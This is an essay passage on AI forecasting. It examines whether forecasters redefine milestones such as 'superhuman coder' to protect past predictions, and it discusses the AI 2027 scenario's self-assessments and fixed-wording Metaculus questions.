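Two questions with fixed wording, one about an easier milestone and one about a harder one, can help readers tell whether a forecast changed because of new evidence or a new definition. If both dates move by a similar amount, the cause is probably general progress in AI. If only the easier milestone's date moves, the cause may be something specific, such as a new result in Montezuma's Revenge.

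However, a system could meet the harder milestone without ever having played Montezuma's Revenge, which the easier one requires, so the harder milestone could arrive first. The gap between the dates therefore reflects more than the difficulty of the extra requirements.

### Whether forecasters move definitions to protect their forecasts

Critics can accuse a forecaster of choosing a new definition of an AI milestone to make an old prediction look right. A definition that is easier to meet helps someone who predicted an early date, and a harder one helps someone who predicted a late one.

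The usual defence of redefining a milestone is that the early definition turned out to be a poor marker of what mattered. *Comments on AI 2027* notes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Keeping chess as the test would have meant declaring AGI in the 1990s. According to the same critique, people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones.

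Henry Papadatos, director of the French non-profit SaferAI, said in press coverage of the AI Futures Project's new model that the term "AGI" means less now that AI systems are already fairly general. He said the term was useful when systems could only play chess or Go.

Forecasters who agree about progress may still disagree about a marker. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still give a late date for human-level AI, because they think the tests are weak evidence of it. A forecaster who comes to agree has a good reason to change the marker.

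The defence is convincing for the change from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. The easier definition brought the date only about seven months closer to the original prediction, and the group published the five-year delay for the old milestone in the same announcement. The next change, to the superhuman AI researcher, made the main milestone harder to reach.

The group's assessments of "AI 2027" are more open to criticism. It estimated in April 2026 that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August that they were moving 70–90% as fast. Between the two assessments it removed some older predictions and changed how it measured the speed-up from AI, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from faster progress.

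The scenario's biggest error concerned how much the public would care about AI. The group had chosen to measure this with a particular survey, which showed no increase. It reported the error but wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. Perhaps it should have, but a forecaster who replaces a measure only after an unwelcome result will look more accurate than they are.

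The Metaculus questions show a drawback of never changing a definition. Fixed criteria prevent anyone from redefining the milestone to make a wrong forecast look right, but whether the milestone counts as reached may come to depend on an old Atari game. The best solution is to leave the old question open and add a new one, so that the old forecast can still be scored.

The definition in "AI 2027" required a superhuman AI researcher to be 30 times as fast as the best humans and 30 times as numerous, but the current definition does not. If an AI meets the current definition in 2027, many people will conclude that the scenario was right about the year, even if the AI does not meet the scenario's definition.
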